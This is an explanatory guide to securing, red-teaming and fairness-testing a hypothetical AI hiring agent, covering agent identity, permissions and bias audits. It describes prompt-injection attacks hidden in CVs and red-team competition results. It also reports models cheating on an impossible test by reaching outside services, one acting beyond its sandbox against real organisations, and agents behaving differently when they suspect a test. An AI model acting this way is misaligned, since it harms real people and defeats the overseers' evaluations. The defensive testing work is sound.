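IMDA sets out four practices for agent identity as interim advice while standards develop. Each agent should have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, as with the signature above. The identity should be tied to a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for the agent. Records should show the capacity in which the agent acted, so that an auditor can separate what the hiring agent did for a named recruiter from what it did in its own right at night. One central system should issue and track all agent identities and their permissions, which also makes it easier to remove the ones nobody needs.

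IMDA asks that an agent's permissions be narrow, limited to a period or session, and non-transferable by default. An agent that needs more permissions should have to request them through a defined process, and the company should record every delegation.

NIST has so far published a consultation and two blog posts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), a concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions, such as how a company might identify its agents and what information about them is essential. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses. The August post uses those comments to list bad habits that agents are reviving, including shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access. NIST gives no figures for how common each is. NIST says companies can already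 issue tokens that are narrow, tied to one destination and created as needed, and it treats these as prerequisites.

The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October and moved from bad habits to design principles. Because these tenets appear in a blog post, a vendor that cites them to advertise an agent identity product as "NIST-compliant" is claiming more than NIST offers. NIST still plans to publish fuller guidance from the project.

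The project also has a large gap. It does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Shaping the future of AI security*. It will therefore give the company little help if an applicant's own agent writes to the hiring agent. The US government also has no unified way to establish agents' identities across its own agencies, as intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

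### Several users, sub-agents and changing permissions

The recruiter's request was simple because it involved one user, one agent and a fixed task. IMDA warns that current systems handle more complex cases poorly. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, similarly told NIST in March that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

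Most login systems assume that each session belongs to one person. Suppose three recruiters on a hiring panel share a chat with the agent. One is allowed to see vacancies 1, 2 and 3, another 2, 3 and 4, and the last 3, 4 and 5. If everyone can read the agent's replies, the safe rule is to use only the rights all three share, which leaves vacancy 3. That may make the agent useless to the panel, and a company under pressure to get work done may give the agent broad rights of its own, which recreates the confused deputy problem. Separate sessions avoid this, provided the agent's memory is separate too. Otherwise the agent could read a file for one recruiter and later repeat its contents to another who isn't allowed to see it, without making a new request for the policy engine to refuse.

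Agents can start other agents and pass authority to them. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which IMDA cites, lists this "recursive delegation" among its main use cases. If the hiring agent starts a sub-agent to verify degrees, the simplest method is to hand over its own token, but the sub-agent could then read everything the hiring agent can, and the log would not distinguish them. It is better for the sub-agent to get its own token from the identity system, with an expiry time no later than the original token's and a subset of the hiring agent's permissions, which need not include sending email. The Five Eyes agencies would forbid agents from delegating without an expiry timer and a record of the chain of grants. A draft standard called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry that record from one agent to the next.

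Sub-agents may exist for only a few seconds, so a risk committee cannot approve each one. The company could instead approve each type of sub-agent once and have software issue a new identity to every copy. Chains that leave the company are harder to manage because the other firm controls its own agents' identities. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD avoids much of this difficulty by confining agents in purchased software to the vendor's own system by default. The same default would prevent the hiring agent from using an outside firm's background-checking agent unless somebody approved an exception.

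Some permissions also need to change during a task. The hiring agent may have good reason to read interview notes once a candidate is on the shortlist, but not before. A fixed label such as "read interview notes" cannot express that condition, but a policy engine can apply it if it knows who is on the shortlist. The engine should get that information from the recruitment database rather than from the agent, because a hidden instruction in a CV could make the agent report that the candidate is already shortlisted.

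When the rules do not cover a situation, developers often have the agent ask a person for permission. NIST warns that this leads to consent fatigue, where people approve requests without reading them. Attackers already exploit the same weakness in logins by sending someone approval prompts until the person taps "yes" to stop them. If the hiring agent asked three times for each of 500 applications, a recruiter who spent five seconds on each prompt would spend about two hours on them. NIST mentions one remedy, a "flight plan", which is a set of actions that the person approves together before the agent starts. The recruiter could approve reading and ranking for vacancy 318 once, and keep their attention for the rejections.

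## How is an agent attacked on purpose to find its weaknesses?

Access rules limit which records the hiring agent could reach if it followed an instruction hidden in a CV. To find out whether it would follow one, the company has to write some and try them. This is called red-teaming, which means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do.

In an attack test, the tester plays an opponent, such as an applicant who wants an undeserved interview. In a provocation test, the tester instead gives the agent honest but awkward work and watches for harm. For example, two applicants might share a name, or a recruiter might ask for the ten best candidates when only six have applied. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make the same distinction. Their example of harm without an attacker is an agent that has to keep a system running and switches off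 security updates because they require restarts.

Impossible tasks can provoke extreme behaviour. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a model a cyber security test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model attempted to cheat by running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test system. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

Accidents happen about as often as awkward cases come up, so in provocation tests the company mainly wants to know the average failure rate over realistic work. IMDA recommends checking before launch whether an agent completes its tasks correctly, follows policy and uses its tools properly. But attackers look for the weakest point and exploit it repeatedly, so an average can hide the failure that is most useful to them.

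### Testing the hiring agent, step by step

The tester starts with a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. The taxonomy is a NIST draft, open for comment until 18 December, and NIST intends it as a common vocabulary for later standards.

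The company's main threat model is an applicant who wants an interview. The applicant can write a CV, a covering letter and replies to the agent's emails. They suspect that an agent reads these but do not know which tools it has. A recruiter who wants to see colleagues' salaries would need a separate threat model, because a recruiter can give the agent instructions directly.

Next, the tester builds a sandbox. The model, prompt and tool descriptions match the registry entry for version 3.2, but stand-ins replace the real tools. The stand-in email tool saves messages to a file instead of sending them. The stand-in personnel database contains invented people, and the tester adds a unique nonsense phrase to each person's interview notes. The tester can then search the saved emails for these phrases to see whose notes leaked. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public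 test environment built on the same principle, with invented emails, calendars and bank accounts and marked places for the attack text.

The tester can start with attacks that worked on other agents. A second language model can adapt these to the hiring agent, examine each failure and try again, thousands of times if necessary. People work more slowly but may think of new kinds of attack. The tester puts each attack where the applicant could have put it, and uses an otherwise identical CV without the hidden text as a control.

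Five attacker goals, ten vacancies and six styles of attack make 300 combinations. The tester resets the sandbox after every run, so that nothing the agent remembers from one attempt affects the next. Each goal needs its own definition of failure:

| Attacker's goal | Where the tester looks | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| A higher place in the ranking | The saved ranking, with and without the hidden text | The applicant rises by more than the usual variation between runs |
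| An interview | The stored emails | Any invitation that no recruiter approved |
| Another applicant's interview notes | The stored emails | Any message containing that person's nonsense phrase |
| An employee's personnel record | The tool calls in the trace | Any request for the record, even one the database refused |
| Hiding a missing qualification | The summary the recruiter reads | The summary omits the gap, although the control run mentioned it |

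The ranking is the hardest to grade, because an applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction may also be the best candidate. The tester can have the agent rank the clean CV twenty times and the altered CV twenty times, then compare the positions.

Ordinary code can grade most of the other goals by inspecting the sandbox after the run. Checking whether the agent read the personnel record also requires the trace, since reading a record leaves the database unchanged. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) therefore grades attacks from both the resulting state and the tool calls. If the database refuses the request, the model has still failed by making it, but the company's other controls have worked. The report should count such cases separately, because a later change in permissions could turn them into data breaches.

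A person or another language model has to read the summary. The tester also needs to know whether the agent can do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a control for this in AgentDojo, in which the agent receives the attacker's task openly, as if from its own user. If the agent cannot do the task even then, its failure to do it during an attack is not evidence that it resisted.

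The report lists attempts and successes for each goal, with the version tested and the trace of every success. The owner then fixes what the tester found, perhaps by removing a permission or adding a guardrail. A retest should include attacks that the person making the fix has not seen, because blocking one wording is easy.

The tester keeps every successful attack as a permanent test and reruns it whenever the model, prompt or tools change. Each test needs more than one run. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a useless fix will pass a single run half the time, but ten runs in a row only about once in a thousand. OpenAI turned failures observed in its long-running agents into tests, and found that better results on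 those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

### What a clean result is worth

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. If none of the 300 attempts on the hiring agent succeeds, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempts, all unsuccessful, the bound is about 1 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). To lower it to 0.1 per cent, the company would need about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

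A success rate of 1 per cent per attempt can still be serious, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If one in fifty of the company's 500 applicants hides an instruction, the agent faces ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If a single attacker submits 100 applications under invented names, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Limiting applications from one source therefore reduces the risk even if the agent itself doesn't improve.

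The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and drawn from the same mix of attacks the agent will meet later. The 300 combinations use only six styles, so if the agent resists a style once, it will probably resist it most of the time. The result gives no bound for any style outside those six.

### From AgentDojo to the 2026 competition

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker's goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which made 629 test cases. In 2024 their attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25 per cent of cases, and in 8 per cent when they added an attack detector. The models also failed more than a third of the ordinary tasks when there was no attack. More capable models tended to be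 easier to hijack, partly because weak ones often could not carry out the attacker's task.

In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which used AgentDojo to test a newer model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and AISI staff then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for the same model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for. A vendor that reports a low success rate on a public set of attacks has therefore mainly shown that its agent resists known attacks.

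CAISI also repeated its attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. Because the rate reached only 80 per cent, some attacks evidently failed nearly every time while others nearly always worked. Repeating one attack on the hiring agent is therefore a poor substitute for trying different ones.

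The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and the success rate for running the program was high. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because an average gives them all equal weight, regardless of how serious they are. For the hiring agent, one leak of interview notes probably matters more than several small changes in ranking.

Public competitions bring in many more attackers. The security company Gray Swan AI held one in March and April 2025, and published the results with AISI in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplace scenarios. Automated graders judged the attempts first, and experts reviewed appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once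 in every scenario.

Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8 per cent compared with 4.2. The hiring agent would face mostly hidden attacks. The organisers later collected 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already worked against some model, so a random attacker would succeed less often.

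Dziemian and colleagues report a later competition on Gray Swan's platform that covered only hidden attacks. This time, an attack in most scenarios succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The makers have since released newer models, so these figures are too old to guide a purchase.

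Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while those that succeeded against one of the weakest models, Qwen3 VL, never worked on Opus. A tester with a small budget should therefore start with attacks that have worked on strong models. One family of attacks that worked on nine models put ordinary content, such as a job application, before the malicious instruction.

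In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI stresses that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones were not consistently safer. The correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. A company should therefore run its own tests on each candidate model for its hiring agent rather than assume that a more capable model will make the agent safer.

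The same results can produce very different success rates. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts but in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent), because one success is enough to count a scenario as broken. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions, because participants could try an attack privately before submitting it. The 2025 organisers divided successes by user sessions and reported an overall rate of 12.7 per cent, but the rate per attempt was about 3.4 per cent. Definitions of success also vary. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks in the human contest counted only if the agent also completed its user's legitimate task, but automated attacks did not have to meet that condition.

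It is also unclear how closely either competition resembles real life. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which a job applicant could not see. But attackers got only one message per attempt, and an applicant could exchange several emails with the hiring agent. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, which does not cover longer exchanges.

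### Tools for red-teaming

Five widely used tools automate parts of this work. The AI Red Teaming Agent is a service in Microsoft's cloud platform, and the other four are open source.

| Tool | What it automates | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| garak (Nvidia) | Sends a large stock of ready-made attacks to a model and flags bad replies | Test what the agent does with its tools |
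| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Rewrites attacks, conducts conversations of several turns, scores replies and stores the results | Write code to connect the agent, and choose goals and scoring rules |
| Promptfoo | Generates attacks from a description of the application, grades the results and repeats the tests when developers change the software | Describe the application accurately and check the grading |
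| Inspect (AISI) | Runs agents with tools in sandboxes, applies graders and records full traces | Supply the scenarios and most of the attacks |
| AI Red Teaming Agent (Microsoft) | Uses PyRIT to run attacks by category of risk, then produces a scorecard with success rates | Add goals specific to the business and read the traces |

garak is quick to start with, but a model that gives polite refusals in a chat might still send the wrong email when it has a tool for it. The hiring company could generate attacks with PyRIT or Promptfoo and run them in Inspect, where its own code can examine the stored emails. It would not have to begin from nothing, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* lets people run AgentDojo's scenarios in Inspect. (The institute has since become CAISI.)

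The company has to define what counts as a failure, because none of these tools can do it. The hiring agent might get full marks on a general scorecard because it never produced offensive text, even if a hidden sentence in a CV could move an applicant up twenty places. Someone who understands recruitment has to write the test for that kind of manipulation.

### When graders make mistakes

A language model can grade thousands of runs, including summaries and other outputs that simple code cannot judge. But the grader reads the same text as the agent, so an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model graders in AgentDojo for this reason. Code that checks the resulting state can't be hijacked this way, but it can contain mistakes. CAISI had to fix several faults in AgentDojo's own scenarios before using them.

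Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low attack success rate. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a grader that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990 will report about 29 successes, nearly three times the true number. People can read all 29 traces and remove the false alarms. The missed success is harder to find because it is among the 971 runs that the grader did not flag.

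AISI dealt with both problems when it built an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests. Staff repeatedly revised the monitor to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor could still miss some cheating, AISI presents its results as lower bounds. The hiring company can check its grader for misses on a small scale by planting known failures among the runs and counting how many the grader finds.

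### When the sandbox differs from real use

Invented data tends to be tidier than real data. Real CVs have broken formatting, missing pages and several languages. The stand-in database may also return results faster or more completely than the real one. An agent may therefore pass every test and then fail on real input, such as a scanned certificate.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a new model on real conversations instead. They took conversations between OpenAI's users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They could compare this replay with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts in 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts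 did so in 7. In the replay's worst miss, one kind of misbehaviour turned out to be 21 times as common as forecast. A mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one seems to have been the main cause.

Tools are the hardest part to replay, because the new model may make a call that the old one never made. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tool's answer. They then asked a judging model to tell a real run from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, the code files, past tool answers and read-only access to network services, the judge made this mistake 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

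The hiring company could replay last month's applications this way before it approves a new version. The method suits provocation tests better than attacks, because an ordinary month may contain no attacks. The paper still describes deliberate stress tests as crucial. Its main study also left out conversations with file attachments, but almost everything the hiring agent reads is an attachment.

An agent can also affect people outside a test if its sandbox is connected to the internet. In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests,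 and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs the tests. For the hiring agent, the equivalent precaution is a sandbox with no route to the real email server.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may alter their behaviour to get good results during an evaluation. A tester can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

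Researchers disagree about how much an agent's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, although the usual worry is that agents behave better when they suspect one. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. A false explanation of what was measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

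peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post based on a few days' work, found a stronger effect. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in one artificial environment, and in 7 per cent after the author added a line identifying it as a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The findings may be compatible, because the added line gave the purpose of the test as well as the fact of it.

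One remedy is to make tests more natural. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5.2 detector to classify runs as tests or real use. It labelled 99 to 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of replayed conversations, which was close to the rate for real conversations. The detector relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The hiring company can remove similar signs from its sandbox by replacing applicant names such as "Test User 1" and email addresses ending in "example.com" with realistic ones.

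Testers should also be reluctant to excuse bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation wasn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

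When an agent suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the tester cannot tell whether it would have behaved as well otherwise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during real use and adversarial audits. The hiring company can also run its own check by occasionally sending the live agent a CV from an invented applicant, with a hidden instruction to do something harmless, such as putting an unusual word in the acknowledgement email. If the word appears, the agent has followed a stranger's instruction while doing its normal work.

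## How is an agent tested for unfair treatment of people?

A red-team tester can prove from a single trace that the hiring agent leaked an interview note, but can rarely prove unfair treatment that way, because a rejection looks much the same in a trace whether or not the applicant's age or ethnic origin affected it. Testers therefore have to compare many decisions. They can compare outcomes across groups of real applicants, or give the agent copies of one application that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the name.

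### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the agent advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the hiring agent advanced 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 144 of the 400 in group B, the selection rates would be 50 and 36 per cent, and group B's impact ratio would be 36 ÷ 50 = 0.72.

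The hiring agent fails the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US guidelines, which treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, treats this threshold as a benchmark rather than a legal verdict, and notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent.

The company also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large:

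z = (0.50 − 0.36) ÷ √(0.444 × 0.556 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 4.4

Here 0.444 is the selection rate across all 1,000 applicants. If the true rates were equal, z would rarely exceed 2, and chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 50,000.

The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. If the agent had advanced 25 of 50 people in group A and 9 of 25 in group B, the ratio would still be 0.72, but z would be only about 1.1. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50 and 45 per cent pass the rule with a ratio of 0.90, although z is about 7. The company should therefore report the ratio, z and the group sizes together.

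These figures don't show why a gap exists. Group B's applicants may have applied more often for the most competitive posts, so the company should also calculate the ratio separately for each type of vacancy.

### Error rates, and why the measures conflict

The impact ratio does not account for whether applicants were qualified. To measure that, the tester needs a judgement of each applicant that does not come from the agent, perhaps from experienced recruiters who read the applications with the names removed. Suppose they judge 300 people in group A and 144 in group B to be qualified.

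| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 300 | 144 |
| Qualified and advanced | 240 | 115 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 60 | 29 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 36% |
| Share of qualified people rejected | 20% | 20% |
| Share of advanced people who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified people advanced | 20% | 11% |

A qualified person has the same chance of advancing in either group, and shortlisted people from both groups are equally likely to be qualified. But the selection rates fail the four-fifths rule, and an unqualified person in group A is nearly twice as likely to advance as one in group B.

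Better engineering can reduce the errors but cannot make all these measures equal. Let b be the share of a group that is qualified, m the share of its qualified people whom the agent rejects, and v the share of its advanced people who are qualified. It follows from the definitions that

share of unqualified people advanced = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If m and v are the same for both groups but b differs, the left-hand side must differ too, unless the agent advances no unqualified people or rejects every qualified one. Even an agent that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.72 here. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the measures in *AgentFairBench*, their set of fairness tests for agents, are subject to such impossibility results.

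The company therefore has to decide which measure matters most. For early screening, the share of qualified people rejected is probably the best choice, because those people lose their chance, while an unqualified person who advances still has to convince a recruiter. But this measure depends on recruiters judging correctly who is qualified. If they undervalued degrees common in group B and 200 of its members were in fact qualified, the agent rejected at least 56 of them, or 28 per cent.

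Two free toolkits, Fairlearn (begun at Microsoft) and AI Fairness 360 (begun at IBM), calculate most of these measures from a table of decisions, outcomes and group labels. They also offer ways to shrink a gap by retraining a prediction model or moving its cut-off score. Their developers designed them for models that turn one row of data into one decision. To use them on the hiring agent, someone at the company first has to extract its decisions from the traces, and the retraining methods don't work for a language model that runs on a supplier's computers.

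### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester submits the same application twice, changing only the name or another sign of the applicant's group. Economists first used the method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

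Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 such pairs each. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the decision differed within 1,396 pairs. Only the white-sounding name advanced in 953 of them, and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different decisions:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

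A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If a similar share of its pairs disagreed, the hiring company would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size.

Gao and colleagues set their models to give repeatable answers, but the hiring agent's answers vary from run to run, so the tester has to separate the effect of the name from ordinary variation. Suppose the agent advances a borderline applicant half the time, at random. Two identical runs will disagree 50 per cent of the time, but among six identical runs at least one will differ from the others 97 per cent of the time. A tester who compares disagreement across six names with disagreement between two identical runs will find almost twice as much as expected and wrongly attribute the excess to the names.

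For scores, the same mistake inflates the apparent effect by a factor of about 2.25 when the variation follows a normal curve. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft, where they reported a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. The remedy is to run the unchanged application six times too and compare the two sets of six results.

Changing names in real CVs is also safer than having a language model invent applicants for each group. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) documents 506 cases in which agents that played people from different social groups made different everyday choices. In nearly half the scenarios, all the agents in at least one group chose the same thing. A model that writes CVs for invented people could easily add stereotypes of this kind, and the paired CVs would then differ in more than the name.

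### Bias over several steps

Applicants to the hiring company must pass a document check, the ranking and a recruiter's approval. Suppose the pass rates at these stages are 80, 50 and 50 per cent for group A, and 72, 45 and 45 per cent for group B. Each stage has a ratio of 0.90 and passes the four-fifths rule. But of 1,000 applicants from each group, 200 from group A and about 146 from group B reach an interview. The ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which fails the rule.

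The company therefore needs the ratio from first application to interview as well as the ratio at each stage. The overall figure can also hide problems. Galdón-Clavell audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. Across about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, 9.0 per cent of women were shortlisted, compared with 11.9 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.76. People aged 55 and over were 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force but absent from the data. A selection rate cannot reveal this exclusion because it covers only people in the pool.

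The arithmetic of stages holds even though Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications, could not separate the platform's effect from the staff's, and has an interest in the conclusion. Eticas, where Galdón-Clavell works, conducts audits of this kind and would benefit from showing that simpler ones fall short.

An agent can also treat people unequally between the stages, even when every email it sends is polite and neutral. It might search the personnel database once for one applicant and three times for another, until it finds an old complaint. It might ask people with foreign degrees for more documents, or refer them to a recruiter more often. Suppose it asks 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B for an extra certificate, and a quarter of those asked in each group never reply. Group A then loses 5 per cent of its applicants and group B loses 10 per cent, although the agent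 has rejected nobody.

The tester can find differences in treatment by using the traces to count searches, document requests, referrals and days of waiting for each group. The tester should run paired applications through the whole harness in the red-team sandbox, because testing the model alone doesn't produce these steps.

There is little evidence on how often agents seek more information about some groups of people than others. Morla and colleagues included a condition in which a model could say it wanted more information before deciding. In the larger hiring test, Haiku, their main model, did so in 10 of 60 cases with Black women's names and 5 of 60 with white women's, a difference that chance could easily explain. They found no significant difference in lending or medical triage either. But each test was a single model call and no tool ran, so the results are weak evidence about agents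 that actually search records.

Changing the screening procedure can also change which applicants pass, even with the same model. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared a single model call with an exchange in which an employer's agent questioned a candidate's agent. Gao and Jiang adjusted the cut-off so that both procedures passed similar numbers of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed the single call in all three runs and 36 passed the two-agent exchange in all three, but only 24 applications were in both groups. When Gao and Jiang ran three more rounds, all 24 shared applications passed every time, compared with 7 of the 12 that only the two-agent exchange had passed. They did not analyse demographic groups. Still, if a new procedure selects different people, a supplier's fairness results for the model alone are weak evidence about the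 hiring agent.

### What studies of language models in hiring have found

Early studies found that names affect how language models treat résumés, but disagreed on which groups benefit. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites two studies from 2024, one by Wilson and Caliskan and another by An and colleagues, in which names that signalled race or gender had this effect. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, note that some studies from 2024 found discrimination against women and others found the reverse.

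The age of the model may explain part of the disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' audit, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names. The 13 models released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of at most 3.0 percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points. A tester should therefore look for gaps in both directions, since rejecting someone for having a white man's name is also unequal treatment.

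Tests with simple prompts may understate bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models in several ways not to discriminate. The models showed little bias when given plain résumés and short instructions. Karvonen and Marks then added details from a real employer, such as its name, location and a description of its culture. One model's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across all the tests, differences in interview rates reached 12 per cent.

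Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning. So a recruiter will probably not find this kind of bias by reading a hiring agent's explanations.

The 2026 results are mixed. Morla and colleagues tested four models on hiring, lending and triage, with 7,909 decisions in all. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a consistent difference between groups in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. One of the four had an impact ratio of 0.77, though the test used only 24 invented profiles. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, describes another study that found almost no effect of race or gender in 30,384 evaluations.

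Much of this work leaves out age, which may be a bigger problem. Bone and colleagues had ten openly available models choose between two applicants, using graduation year to signal age. They compared each model before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but 3.6 per cent less likely to choose applicants over 45.

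It also made the models agree more often. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, and ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. An employer that audits only its own agent cannot detect this effect. If every employer's agent rejects the same people, a small bias at each company can keep someone out of work altogether.

### Do paired tests predict real outcomes?

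Supporters of paired tests value them because the tester changes only the name, so a consistent difference in the model's responses must come from it. But Morla and colleagues checked the names they used and found that they signalled social class as well as race, so a model may be responding to either.

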